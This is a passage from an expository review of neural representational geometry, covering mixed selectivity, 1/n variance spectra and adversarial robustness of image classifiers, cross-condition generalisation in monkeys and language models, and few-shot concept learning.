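So the two results don't conflict. Johnston and colleagues also tested decoding one feature at a time and found that mixing helped, but they used a maximum-likelihood decoder. A network could implement this decoder with an extra layer of units, one per condition, that compete to match the response, but not with the single readout unit that is standard in most of this literature.

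The advantage also depends on how noise enters and how errors are scored. Input noise that shifts a stimulus to a neighbouring value produces the same error rate in codes of every order, and Johnston and colleagues found that larger input disturbances could make some mixed codes worse. A fully mixed code makes its errors at random, so it may mistake an angle of 90 degrees for 180 as easily as for 100. When the researchers scored errors by their squared size, pure and less mixed codes did best at low energy. Letting each neuron respond to a wider range of values made errors smaller but more frequent.

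Mixed codes also need more neurons. With three features of five values each, the pure code needs 15, a code that mixes two features at a time needs 75, and the fully mixed code needs 125. Johnston and colleagues therefore included a fixed amount of energy for maintaining each neuron. Some mixed code still beat the pure one whenever the total energy exceeded n²K² units, where one unit maintains one neuron. Their analysis predicts that neurons should mix fewer features in brain areas that need finer distinctions.

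As evidence that brains use mixing for reliability, they analysed recordings from a parietal area of monkeys that had to remember the category of a moving pattern while making an unrelated eye movement. Of 61 neurons, 40 were tuned to the category or the eye movement alone and 31 to a combination, although the task did not require reading out the combination. This fits their account, but they acknowledge that random connections would also produce mixing, even if it had no benefit. They also discuss a more suggestive study, in which bats' head-direction cells leaned towards mixed coding during fast manoeuvres, when there is little time to average, and towards pure coding during steady flight.

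### How fast the variance must fall

Averaging and decoding deal with noise inside the network, but the effect of a small change in the input depends on how far it moves the whole activity pattern. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2019) links this sensitivity to how quickly variance falls from one principal component to the next.

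Experimenters recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. The variance of the nth principal component of the neural responses was proportional to 1/n. This pattern persisted after they removed the power-law spectrum that natural images have.

The ring of direction-tuned units shows why the rate matters. Its components are waves around the circle, and a wave with p cycles changes p times as fast as a wave with one. If λ_p is the variance of the wave with p cycles, a small turn δ moves the activity by a squared distance proportional to

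δ² × (λ₁ + 4λ₂ + 9λ₃ + … + p²λ_p + …)

Fine waves therefore have a large effect even when they carry little variance. The sum stays finite only if λ_p falls faster than 1/p³.

If the variances fall as 1/p⁴, a turn of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) changes the activity by 0.9% of the typical distance between the patterns for two random headings. If they fall as 1/p², the same turn changes it by 10% of that distance. Making the turn a hundred times smaller shrinks the change a hundredfold in the first code but only tenfold in the second, which is continuous but too jagged to have a slope anywhere. With a flat spectrum, even the smallest turn would give an unrelated pattern.

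With d input variables instead of one, about p^d waves have up to p cycles, so the nth component has roughly n^(1/d) cycles. The sum then stays finite only if the variance of the nth component falls faster than

1 / n^(1 + 2/d)

The required exponent is 3 for one input variable, 2 for two and 1.25 for eight, and it approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. Stringer and colleagues proved this bound for the limit of infinitely many neurons and confirmed its prediction that simpler image sets should produce faster decay. On their account, the 1/n spectrum makes the code about as high-dimensional as it can be while remaining smooth.

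Real populations are finite, so a spectrum that decays too slowly makes their responses steep without causing a literal break. The bound also concerns only the average response to small changes, so a smooth code can still be very sensitive in a few directions, which matters if someone deliberately searches for them.

Later analyses support the high dimensionality more firmly than they support the exact law. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* applies a nonlinear estimator to the same mouse data and finds an intrinsic dimensionality of about 150, close to the participation ratio, so the code is not just a curved low-dimensional manifold. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses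 in the visual cortex*, however, fits the mouse data better with two exponents, with a faster decay in the later components. The mouse code would then be smoother than the bound requires.

Findings in humans also differ. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues for a power-law spectrum throughout the visual cortex, while Chorghay, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, found one in most visual areas but not in certain higher ones. They also found a power law in artificial networks trained without labels, which disappeared after they fine-tuned the networks on a specific task. They conclude that the spectrum depends on what the system is computing.

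### Tests on artificial networks

Artificial networks allow a direct test because experimenters can impose a spectrum and then disturb the input. The usual disturbance is an adversarial attack, a small change to an image designed to make the network misclassify it. A simple version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), shifts each pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error.

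Redundancy does not protect against adversarial perturbations. Suppose 784 pixels each carry a signal of a, and a readout classifies the input by the sign of their sum. Random shifts of ±ε mostly cancel, typically changing the sum by about 28ε, compared with a signal of 784a. An attacker can shift every pixel by ε against the signal, which changes the sum by 784ε and flips the answer once ε exceeds a. Adding pixels makes the readout more robust to random shifts but leaves this threshold unchanged.

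Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits with a penalty that pushed the spectrum of a hidden layer towards 1/n. A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units became much more robust to two kinds of attack without seeing any attacked images in training. The penalty also raised the layer's dimensionality. The smoothness bound does not explain the gain in robustness, since it only rules out spectra that decay too slowly.

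In a deeper network with three fully connected hidden layers, imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last layer alone had no effect on robustness, while imposing it on all three helped. Flattening the spectrum of the middle layer made the network less robust, and a 1/n spectrum in the last layer did not reverse this. In a convolutional network, imposing the spectrum on the last layer alone was enough to improve robustness. Directly penalising the network's sensitivity to its input gave better protection against attacks, and those networks did not have a 1/n spectrum. However, the convolutional networks with the spectral penalty did better on images with random noise. A 1/n spectrum is therefore one way to gain robustness, and the best way depends on the type of disturbance.

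Two studies from 2025 link adversarial vulnerability to the later, low-variance components. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning (2025)* compares end-to-end training with a local learning method. Both produce spectra with two exponents, but the later part decays more slowly after end-to-end training, and those networks are less robust. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification (2025)* shows in theory that, for a task whose answer depends on the strongest input component, attacks succeed less often when the input spectrum is steeper. Among classifiers that match the true rule equally well, those whose remaining weight falls on low-variance components are easier to fool. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations (2026)* notes that most theories treat the spectrum as fixed, although training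 changes it. A correlation between spectrum and robustness in trained networks may therefore reflect a common cause.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures dimensionality in the space of images. The paper samples from the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an undefended network trained on small photographs, this set had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set that extends along nearly every dimension of image space passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as this dimensionality fell, but the dimensionality was still about 250 for the most robust networks.

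This does not mean that low-dimensional hidden layers are robust. A network that reduces each image to one weighted sum of its pixels has a one-dimensional hidden code, yet the images it assigns to a class fill half of image space. The effective rank of a layer is a graded count of the directions that its weights use. *The Grokked Illusion (2026)* describes earlier work that associated low effective rank with resistance to adversarial attacks, but finds in its own experiments that high effective rank is associated with resistance to injected noise.

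Even for one network, two measures of robustness can disagree. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them on attacked images of three types. They measured how much accuracy each network lost under its own type of attack, and how far attacks moved its internal representations. The networks that lost the least accuracy had the largest movements of the defended networks. Much of this reversal comes from unequal attacks. At the same nominal strength, one type cost an undefended network 23 percentage points of accuracy and another only 5.5. When Ismalej and colleagues' networks faced the same strong FGSM attack, the two measures agreed on the order:

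| Training | Accuracy lost | Relative movement of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| On FGSM attacks | 33 points | 0.21 |
| On the weakest type of attack | 72 points | 0.30 |
| No defence | 86 points | 0.41 |

Adding noise can also help protect a network against attacks. Preble and colleagues took a trained network that classifies images of clothing and recorded how attacks changed the activity in its second layer. They then added random noise with the same covariance as these changes to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. Under a fairly strong attack, the network classified 54% of images correctly. When the noise had the same total strength but was independent across units, accuracy was 37% if the noise kept each unit's variance and 26% if all units had equal noise. The correlated noise pushes the decision boundary away from the directions in which attacks move the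 activity, without blurring the directions that distinguish the classes. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images.

The protection carried over from one kind of attack to another, and even noise modelled on the effects of random pixel noise worked about as well. But noise modelled on one kind of natural change, such as motion blur, gave little or no protection against most others.

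## Generalising to combinations of conditions never seen in training

Redundancy helps a readout tolerate new noise on conditions seen in training, but it does not help with conditions left out of training, because copying units does not change the relative positions of the conditions in activity space. A learned rule generalises to new combinations when changing one variable, such as shape, shifts the activity in roughly the same direction whatever the values of the other variables.

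### Measuring transfer

Cross-condition generalisation performance measures a readout's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, whereas ordinary held-out accuracy measures it on new trials of the training conditions. For eight conditions split evenly into two classes, Bernardi and colleagues train a readout on three conditions from each class and test it on the remaining two. They repeat this for all 16 ways of choosing the left-out conditions and average the results. Ordinary held-out accuracy is always at least as high as cross-condition generalisation performance.

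To estimate chance performance, they move the average patterns to random positions, keeping the total spread and the shape of the noise, and repeat the analysis many times. They say a variable is in an abstract format if it transfers significantly better than in these random arrangements.

The parallelism score is computed without a readout. Subtracting the average pattern for the blue circle from that for the blue triangle gives the direction in which shape moves the activity when the colour is blue, and the red shapes give another such direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A rule that splits eight conditions into two classes of four gives four such directions, with six angles between them. Bernardi and colleagues average the six cosines for each of the 24 ways of pairing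 conditions across the classes and report the highest average. Taking the highest average slightly raises the score even for random arrangements, so they compare scores with those of shuffled data.

High parallelism usually predicts good transfer, but not always. Suppose two units respond as follows:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 |
| Red triangle | 0 | −1 |
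| Red circle | −2 | −1 |

Shape changes unit 1 by 2 for both colours, so the parallelism score is 1. A readout trained on the blue shapes puts its boundary where unit 1's activity is 1. It classifies both red shapes as circles, so its accuracy on them is 50%. The readout has the right weights, but colour also changes unit 1, so the threshold is wrong for red shapes. Good transfer therefore also requires different variables to change the activity in perpendicular directions.

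### Random, clustered and factorised codes

If every condition evokes an unrelated random pattern across many units, all the patterns are about equally far apart, like the corners of the tetrahedron. Changing the shape then moves the activity in one direction for blue and in a perpendicular direction for red. Training on some conditions gives the readout no information about the others, so a left-out condition is equally likely to fall on either side of the boundary. A linear readout can learn any of the 35 balanced rules over eight conditions, but none of them generalises to conditions left out of training.

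In a clustered code, all conditions that share the same value of one variable evoke nearly the same pattern. If the blue conditions form one cluster and the red conditions another, a colour readout trained on any one blue and any one red condition works for the others. But the conditions within a cluster differ only by noise, so no readout can tell a triangle from a circle. With eight conditions in two tight clusters, the mean accuracy over the 35 balanced rules is 63%, compared with 77% for the cube and 100% for random patterns.

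A factorised code gives each variable its own direction, as when the conditions lie at the corners of a square or a cube. Linear readouts of all the variables can then generalise to unseen combinations, but a linear readout cannot compute XOR.

Transfer can also fall below chance. Suppose a readout learns XOR on the flat square from the blue shapes only, responding to the blue circle and not to the blue triangle. It has in effect learned to detect circles, so it gets both red shapes wrong. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports transfer significantly below chance as "inverted axis generalization", separately from a failure to transfer.

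### Raising the square by a height h

If the third unit has activity h × a × b, where a is shape and b is colour, the four conditions form the flat square at h = 0 and the tetrahedron at h = 1. Raising h above 1 moves the code further from the square.

A readout that learns shape from the two blue conditions, (1, 1, h) and (−1, 1, −h), gets weights proportional to their difference, (1, 0, h), and a threshold of zero. Its summed input is then

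- a(1 + h²) for blue shapes
- a(1 − h²) for red shapes

If h is below 1, the sum for red shapes has the correct sign. At h = 1 it is zero, and the readout is at chance. Above 1 it has the wrong sign, so the readout classifies every red triangle as a circle.

The cause is an ambiguity in the training data. For blue shapes b is 1, so a × b equals a, and the labels are equally consistent with responding to a and responding to the product. The readout relies more on whichever signal is stronger. For red shapes a and a × b differ, so the stronger signal determines the answer.

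XOR is separable for every h above zero, with a margin of h. The table adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each unit:

| Height h | Parallelism of shape | Accuracy on red shapes after training on blue | Accuracy on XOR after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 92% | 99.9% |
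| 1 | 0 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

(Each readout's weights point from the average pattern of one class to that of the other.)

At h = 0.5, the compromise described earlier, transfer and XOR both work with few errors, but this becomes harder as noise grows. Doubling the noise at h = 0.5 lowers transfer accuracy to 91% and XOR accuracy to 84%, and changing h can then improve one only by lowering the other.

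Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give general versions of these results. If ν is the variance along the XOR direction divided by the variance along the shape direction, the parallelism of shape is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

For the raised square, ν is h². They also show that the error rate on the left-out conditions is approximately Q(dα/(2σ)). Here d is the distance between those conditions, α is the parallelism, σ is the noise along the readout's direction, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. This approximation assumes that the threshold lies midway between the left-out conditions, as it does for the raised square but not for the slanted arrangement in the earlier example.

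The systematic failure above h = 1 shows up in cross-condition accuracy but would not show up in the score of Bernardi and colleagues. That score is the highest value over all pairings, and pairing the blue triangle with the red circle, and the red triangle with the blue circle, always gives perpendicular directions, so the score never falls below zero.

### What survives a random expansion

A random expansion does not produce a completely random code if its inputs have structure. Suppose each condition combines one of two stimulus patterns with one of two context patterns. Conditions with the same stimulus are half alike in the input layer and stay partly alike after the threshold. If their correlation in the expanded layer is k, the parallelism of each variable is k/(1 − k):

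| Coding level | Correlation k | Parallelism | Equivalent height h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.87 |

All three codes generalise to the left-out conditions when there is no noise. But these conditions lie closer to the decision boundary than the trained ones, and their margin equals the trained margin multiplied by the parallelism. At a coding level of 0.01, their margin is only 14% of the trained margin, so a little noise can cause errors. As the code becomes extremely sparse, it approaches the random code, which performs at chance on the left-out conditions.

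Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with two common kinds of nonlinear unit, parallelism is never stronger in the units' outputs than in their summed inputs, and is generally weaker. To test this in a trained language model, Gemma 4, they replaced the nonlinearity in one processing block with a function that leaves its input unchanged. Parallelism, measured using words with the same meaning, rose for all 18 pairs of languages they tested. Readouts transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the pairs, though the average gain in transfer was only about one percentage point.

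Lippl (2025), in *The role of mixed selectivity and representation learning for compositional generalization*, explains that a linear readout of a fixed mixed code responds to a new combination by summing the contributions of its familiar parts. This is enough for a surprisingly broad range of tasks, but not for transitive equivalence, such as inferring that A matches C after learning that A matches B and B matches C. Networks that change their representation during training can learn transitive equivalence. Even on tasks that a sum can solve, success depends heavily on the geometry of the code and on which conditions the training includes.

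### Context, value and action in the monkey brain

Bernardi and colleagues looked for abstract variables in two monkeys that had learned to infer a hidden context. On each trial a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images and only avoided a time-out for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials the context switched without warning, reversing the correct action for every image and changing the reward for two of them. The four images in two contexts gave eight conditions, which covered every combination of context, reward value and action.

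After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. They then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, which suggests that they inferred the switch rather than relearning each image separately.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. They analysed all 35 balanced rules, without favouring context, value and action. Just before the neurons could respond to a new image, a readout could decode most of the rules, as measured by ordinary held-out accuracy, but very few were abstract. Context and the previous trial's value were abstract in all three areas. The previous action was abstract in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although a readout could decode it there.

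Mean accuracy over all balanced rules, the measure of shattering dimensionality, was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral area and 0.74 in the cingulate area. These values alone do not rule out a purely factorised code, because a noise-free cube scores 0.77 with simple readouts. Bernardi and colleagues therefore simulated noisy box-shaped codes whose sides were adjusted to match the cross-condition accuracies of the recordings. In every simulation, mean accuracy over the rules was lower than in the real neurons. The recorded geometry thus resembled a box distorted enough to add flexibility but not enough to destroy transfer, like the square raised to h = 0.5.

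The geometry changed within a trial. After the image appeared, mean accuracy over the rules rose to 0.88 or more in each area, and the current trial's value and action became abstract in all three. Context could still be decoded in the dorsolateral area with an accuracy of about 0.9, but its cross-condition accuracy fell to chance. At this point the monkey has to combine context with the image to choose an action, so Bernardi and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mixing may explain the change. They could not test this because the decision happened too fast for the analysis.

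Errors provide limited evidence linking this geometry to behaviour. Before a monkey made a mistake, cross-condition accuracy for context was 11 percentage points lower in the hippocampus and about 7 points lower in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by an average of 5 to 7 points, which was not significant given uncertainties of 9 to 11 points, so we cannot conclude from these data that errors disturb the geometry more than the information about context.

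The left-out conditions were new only to the readout, since the monkeys had practised all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that transfer in a readout predicts how an animal would behave in a new situation. They acknowledge that a large look-up table of trial sequences could support the same inference without representing context.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, could intervene directly on the geometry. They turned a similar task into text, with four made-up words, two responses and a hidden context that reversed the correct responses. They ran it on open-weight Llama and Qwen models and separated the sessions in which a model inferred the context switch after one error from those in which it did not. A context readout trained on some words and tested on others was 85% accurate in the first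 group and 75% in the second. A readout of word identity transferred across contexts with 99% accuracy in both groups.

Zeng and Wang then trained the models to make the directions for context, response and outcome more parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions in which the models showed inference rose from 16% to 43%. Applying the constraint to the lower layers alone had little effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the constraint groups the model's activity by the true context, so part of the gain may come from the information this gave the models about which trials belong together. Ordinary training on sequences from the task, without the constraint, raised the share more, to 76%, and also made the context directions more parallel.

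### Why training on many tasks factorises a code

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked how a network could recover a factorised code from a high-dimensional one. They used a network to scramble five continuous variables into a sparse code with a participation ratio of about 190. A readout trained on this code over half of the variables' range did much worse on the other half. They then trained a second network on the same code to perform several classification tasks at once, each defined by a random flat boundary through the five-dimensional space of variables.

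With one task, the activity before the output layer collapsed onto a line, the simplest form of the clustered code. With eight tasks, new readouts trained on half of the space classified the other half with more than 90% accuracy. With nine tasks, a linear readout could also recover the variables' values in that other half, explaining over 80% of the variance, although the training labels recorded only which side of a boundary each input was on.

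The network can generalise to unseen combinations because its tasks are related. All the outputs must be weighted sums of activity in its last layer. When the tasks are defined by many random boundaries through a five-dimensional space, their correct outputs are correlated and vary mainly along five directions. Training strengthens activity along those directions. With P tasks and D variables, it strengthens about P or D directions, whichever is smaller.

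Johnston and Fusi also trained networks on tasks without this common structure, dividing the space into a grid of chambers and assigning each chamber to one of two classes at random. The answers to these tasks are almost uncorrelated, so P tasks need about P directions, and networks trained only on them did not develop abstract codes. When networks learned 15 flat-boundary tasks alongside 45 grid tasks, however, the code stayed strongly abstract, with smaller nonlinear components for the grid tasks.

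A readout needed almost as few labelled examples to learn a new flat-boundary task from the trained code as from the five variables themselves. This count excludes the labelled data used to train the network on the original tasks. The second network had also seen the whole space during training, so the results show that a new readout can transfer, but not that the network can handle parts of the space it has never seen.

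Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, turned this into a theorem about networks that receive a stream of noisy observations and must perform several classifications. It has four conditions:

- The boundaries are flat in the space of the D underlying variables.
- There are at least D tasks, and their boundaries face in enough different directions to span the space.
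- The observations contain noise.
- The network's outputs are the correct probabilities for each class.

The network's internal state must then contain the best estimate of all D variables, and a linear readout can approximately extract this estimate if the output function is standard. If the number of tasks is much larger than D and the boundaries are random, the directions that encode different variables also become perpendicular.

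The noise is essential because it makes each probability depend on the distance from a boundary. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of the boundary x is on. Suppose that after several observations the estimate of a variable x has a standard deviation of 0.2. If a network gives a probability of 84% that x is above zero, its estimate must be 0.2, one standard deviation above the boundary. A probability of 97.7% means an estimate of 0.4. Distances from D suitably placed boundaries determine a position in D dimensions.

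The theorem alone does not guarantee transfer. The tetrahedron's first unit is a perfect linear copy of shape, but a readout trained only on blue shapes still fails because it also relies on the third unit. Experiments therefore have to show that trained networks keep such extra signals weak. In recurrent networks trained on many tasks with two variables, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear readout on three of the four quadrants and tested it on the fourth. It explained 96% of the variance there, compared with 97% when they trained it on all four. Networks with a GPT-2-type architecture transferred well after training on as few as two tasks. Adding noise during training improved transfer. With enough noise, three tasks worked as well as twelve, although the networks classified slightly less accurately in training.

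Yang and colleagues calculated how the choice of tasks sets the final geometry in a simplified linear network with one hidden layer. After training, ν in the hidden layer is the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the required outputs. If the network has to report only shape and colour, ν is zero for the outputs, so parallelism ends at 1 whatever the inputs are. If the inputs form a tetrahedron, where ν is 1, adding an XOR output with a quarter of the variance of the shape output gives ν = 0.5 and a parallelism of one third. An XOR output of equal variance leaves parallelism at zero. In networks of ReLU units, the final geometry depends more on the inputs. Even with only shape and colour as outputs, parallelism reaches 1 only if ν in the inputs is at most 1.

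In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) examined networks trained to output only XOR from inputs that form a flat square. The hidden layer had low parallelism and poor cross-condition accuracy for XOR, whichever nonlinearity the network used.

### Unseen combinations in vision models

These results show that factorised codes are sufficient for transfer. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask whether such codes are also necessary. They study a fixed network that turns each image into a pattern of activity, with linear readouts trained on some combinations of concepts. The readouts must classify every unseen combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were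 trained on. For two-valued concepts and standard training, Uselis and colleagues prove that each pattern must then be a sum of one contribution per concept, with the contributions of different concepts perpendicular to each other.

This proof relies heavily on the requirement of equal probabilities. The raised square at h = 0.5 is not a sum of contributions from shape and colour, but a maximum-margin readout trained on any three of its corners classifies the fourth correctly. The left-out corner has only a third of the margin of the others, so the readout's confidence depends on which corners it has seen. Perfect factorisation is therefore necessary for equal confidence on old and new combinations, but not for classifying the new ones correctly.

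Current vision models satisfy the condition only partly. Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from captioned images, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. Sums of one contribution per concept explained 40 to 60% of the variance in the directions that the readouts used, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, while directions for the same concept had a cosine of about 0.54.

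They also trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. In all three datasets, models with more additive representations were more accurate on the unseen combinations. This agrees with the theory, but the models differ in many ways, and better training could make a model both more additive and more accurate without one causing the other.

### When shared structure slows learning

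In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found that two tasks with the same structure were harder to learn together than two with different structures. They had expected the same structure to make learning easier, as it should if common structure lets a rule carry over.

Their 54 participants predicted whether a seed would grow or die. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on the amounts of sun and water, shown by the strength of two symbols. For the other, it depended on the seed's position on the screen. Both displays appeared on every trial, and the kind of seed determined which one mattered. For half of the participants, the two tasks followed the same pattern of outcomes, and for the other half, one pattern was a flipped version of the other. The tasks alternated throughout training.

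During training, people with matching tasks were right on 60.4% of trials and people with different tasks on 66.6%. In a later test without feedback, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Both groups were right on about 66% of trials with new stimuli, so the shared structure did not improve generalisation either. Participants received new feedback and could adjust on every training trial, so the experiment cannot separate learning from few examples from learning in few updates.

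Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields suggest an explanation. During training, the activity patterns for the two tasks were positively correlated in people whose tasks matched and negatively correlated in the others. By the test, they were negatively correlated in both groups, which suggests that practice had separated the two tasks.

Menghi and colleagues reproduced the effect in small networks by changing how similar the inputs for the two tasks were:

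| Inputs of the two tasks | Which pair of tasks the network learned in fewer updates |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | No difference |
| Partly overlapping directions | Different structures |
| Identical | Same structure, by a wide margin |

Shared structure helped only when the two tasks also had identical inputs. In that case they are a single task, and the network can ignore the cue. When the inputs overlap only partially, the network has to separate the two sets, and it does so more slowly if the tasks have the same structure.

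The training schedule may matter too. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton and colleagues (2025) taught tasks one after the other. When the two tasks were similar, networks reused the same subspace of activity, which sped up learning but interfered with what they already knew. When the tasks were dissimilar, networks used a perpendicular subspace for the second, which they learned more slowly while keeping the first intact. Menghi and colleagues suggest that learning tasks in blocks could reduce the interference they found by letting people separate the tasks before having to switch between them.

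## How dimensionality changes the error after few and many examples

Researchers often say that low-dimensional representations generalise better. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that image-recognition networks tend to classify new images more accurately when the activity in their last layer has a low intrinsic dimensionality. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a readout can learn a new category from fewer examples when the activity has more dimensions.

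Both can be right, because "the dimensionality of the representation" can refer to different sets of points. In a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the within-class dimensionality describes the patterns that photographs of one category evoke, a set known as a class manifold. The between-class dimensionality describes the 1,000 average patterns, one per category, and the population dimensionality describes all the patterns together. If training collapses each category's patterns to a single point, the within-class dimensionality is zero, but the averages can still span 999 directions. The averages can also lie along one line while the patterns within each category vary in a hundred other directions.

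### Learning a new class from one example

Sorscher and colleagues froze ResNet50, an image-recognition network trained on 1,000 categories, and trained a readout to tell apart pairs of new categories, such as coatis and numbats. The readout averages the network's activity patterns for each category's training images into a prototype, and assigns a new image to the category with the nearer prototype. This is a linear readout whose weights are the difference between the two prototypes and whose boundary lies midway between them.

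The readout classified 98.6% of new images correctly with five training images per category, and 92.0% with one. The same rule scored only about 50 to 65% on raw pixels or on the last layer of an untrained network. These figures measure the readout's sample efficiency, not counting the images used to train the network itself. They do not measure learning speed, because the readout calculates its weights directly.

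To explain the accuracy, Sorscher and colleagues approximate each class manifold by an ellipsoid. The probability that the readout mistakes a new member of class a for class b is then Q(SNR), where Q(z) is again the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(m D_a) + V_b/m + V_a)

- m is the number of training examples per class.
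- R_a² and R_b² are the squared radii of the classes, meaning the average squared distance of a class's patterns from its centre.
- S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a².
- D_a is the within-class dimensionality of class a, measured by the participation ratio.
- V_a and V_b are the overlaps. They measure how much each class varies along the line that joins the centres, and they are zero if it varies only at right angles to that line.

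In the simplest case, the classes have equal radii, the overlaps are zero, S is 0.5 and the readout gets one example of each class. The formula then reduces to SNR = 0.25 × √D. Increasing D from 10 to 100 raises the SNR from 0.79 to 2.5 and lowers the error from 21% to 0.6%.

The distances that the readout compares explain the difference. Two members of the same class are far apart if they deviate from its centre in opposite directions, and close together if they deviate in similar directions. In many dimensions, two random deviations are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two members of a class is nearly always close to 2R². Its standard deviation is 2R²/√D, which is 0.63R² in 10 dimensions and 0.2R² in 100. The squared distance to the example from the other class is 2.5R². The gap of 0.5R² is therefore well above the chance variation in 100 dimensions but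 below it in 10.

This benefit comes from spreading a fixed amount of variation over more directions, whereas adding new variation raises the error. If a class with 10 equally strong directions gains 90 more of the same strength, its squared radius grows tenfold and S falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The signal-to-noise ratio drops from 0.79 to 0.25, and the error rises from 21% to 40%. The formula therefore does not imply that a representation should keep every irrelevant detail of an image.

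The errors of 21% and 0.6% are also based on all members of a class being equally far from its centre. If their positions along each direction instead follow a bell curve, some members lie much farther out than others, and the errors with one example rise to 29% and 3.9%. The short formula omits this effect because it shrinks quickly as the number of examples grows.

When the two classes have unequal radii, the readout's error differs between them. If class a has twice the squared radius of class b, with S = 0.5 and m = 1, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the readout is at chance on new members of class a. A single example of the wider class usually lies far from that class's centre, so a new member of the class can be closer to the example of the compact class. In ResNet50, a readout with one example each of prairie gentian and plumbago recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of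 plumbagos.

### Why the advantage fades with more examples

Averaging m examples divides the noise in the prototype by m. In the formula, the term 1/(m D_a) depends only on the product of examples and dimensions, so with no overlaps, ten examples in 10 dimensions give the same 0.6% error as one example in 100. The overlap V_a does not shrink, because it comes from the new image that the readout has to classify. With S = 0.5, equal radii and an overlap of 0.02 for each class, the errors are:

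| Examples per class | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 13% |
| 5 | 12% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Unlimited | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The table holds the overlap fixed, but in practice overlaps tend to fall as dimensionality rises because each direction carries a smaller share of the variation. Higher dimensionality can therefore also lower the error that remains after many examples.

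That remaining error arises because this readout uses only the class averages. A linear readout that also accounts for the variation around them can tilt its boundary to avoid the overlapping directions, and it can reach zero error if a flat boundary separates the classes. Sorscher and colleagues found that such a readout did about as well as the prototype rule up to roughly eight examples and better after that.

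Dimensionality also affects which learning rule is best. The prototype rule averages the examples of each class, while the nearest-example rule stores them all and copies the label of the nearest one. Psychologists have long debated which rule people use. Sorscher and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for the nearest-example rule to outperform the prototype rule grows exponentially with the within-class dimensionality D, roughly as e^(D/10) in ResNet50. That is about 3 examples for 10 dimensions and 55 for 40. Laboratory experiments with simple artificial categories and many examples could therefore favour the nearest-example rule even if averaging works better for natural categories with few examples.

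A readout that samples only M units loses a factor of √(1 + D/M) in signal-to-noise ratio, so it needs more connections when the within-class dimensionality D is higher. The loss is still small for ResNet50's last layer, where classes have about 35 dimensions and sampling 200 units lowers the ratio by about 8%.

### Distance and dimension in brains and networks

According to the formula, a network can improve by moving class centres apart, spreading each class over more directions or reducing overlaps. Sorscher and colleagues found that accuracy after five examples improved steadily through the layers of trained networks. In the early layers, within-class dimensionality grew greatly and overlaps shrank. In the last few layers, the distance between centres rose sharply while dimensionality fell.

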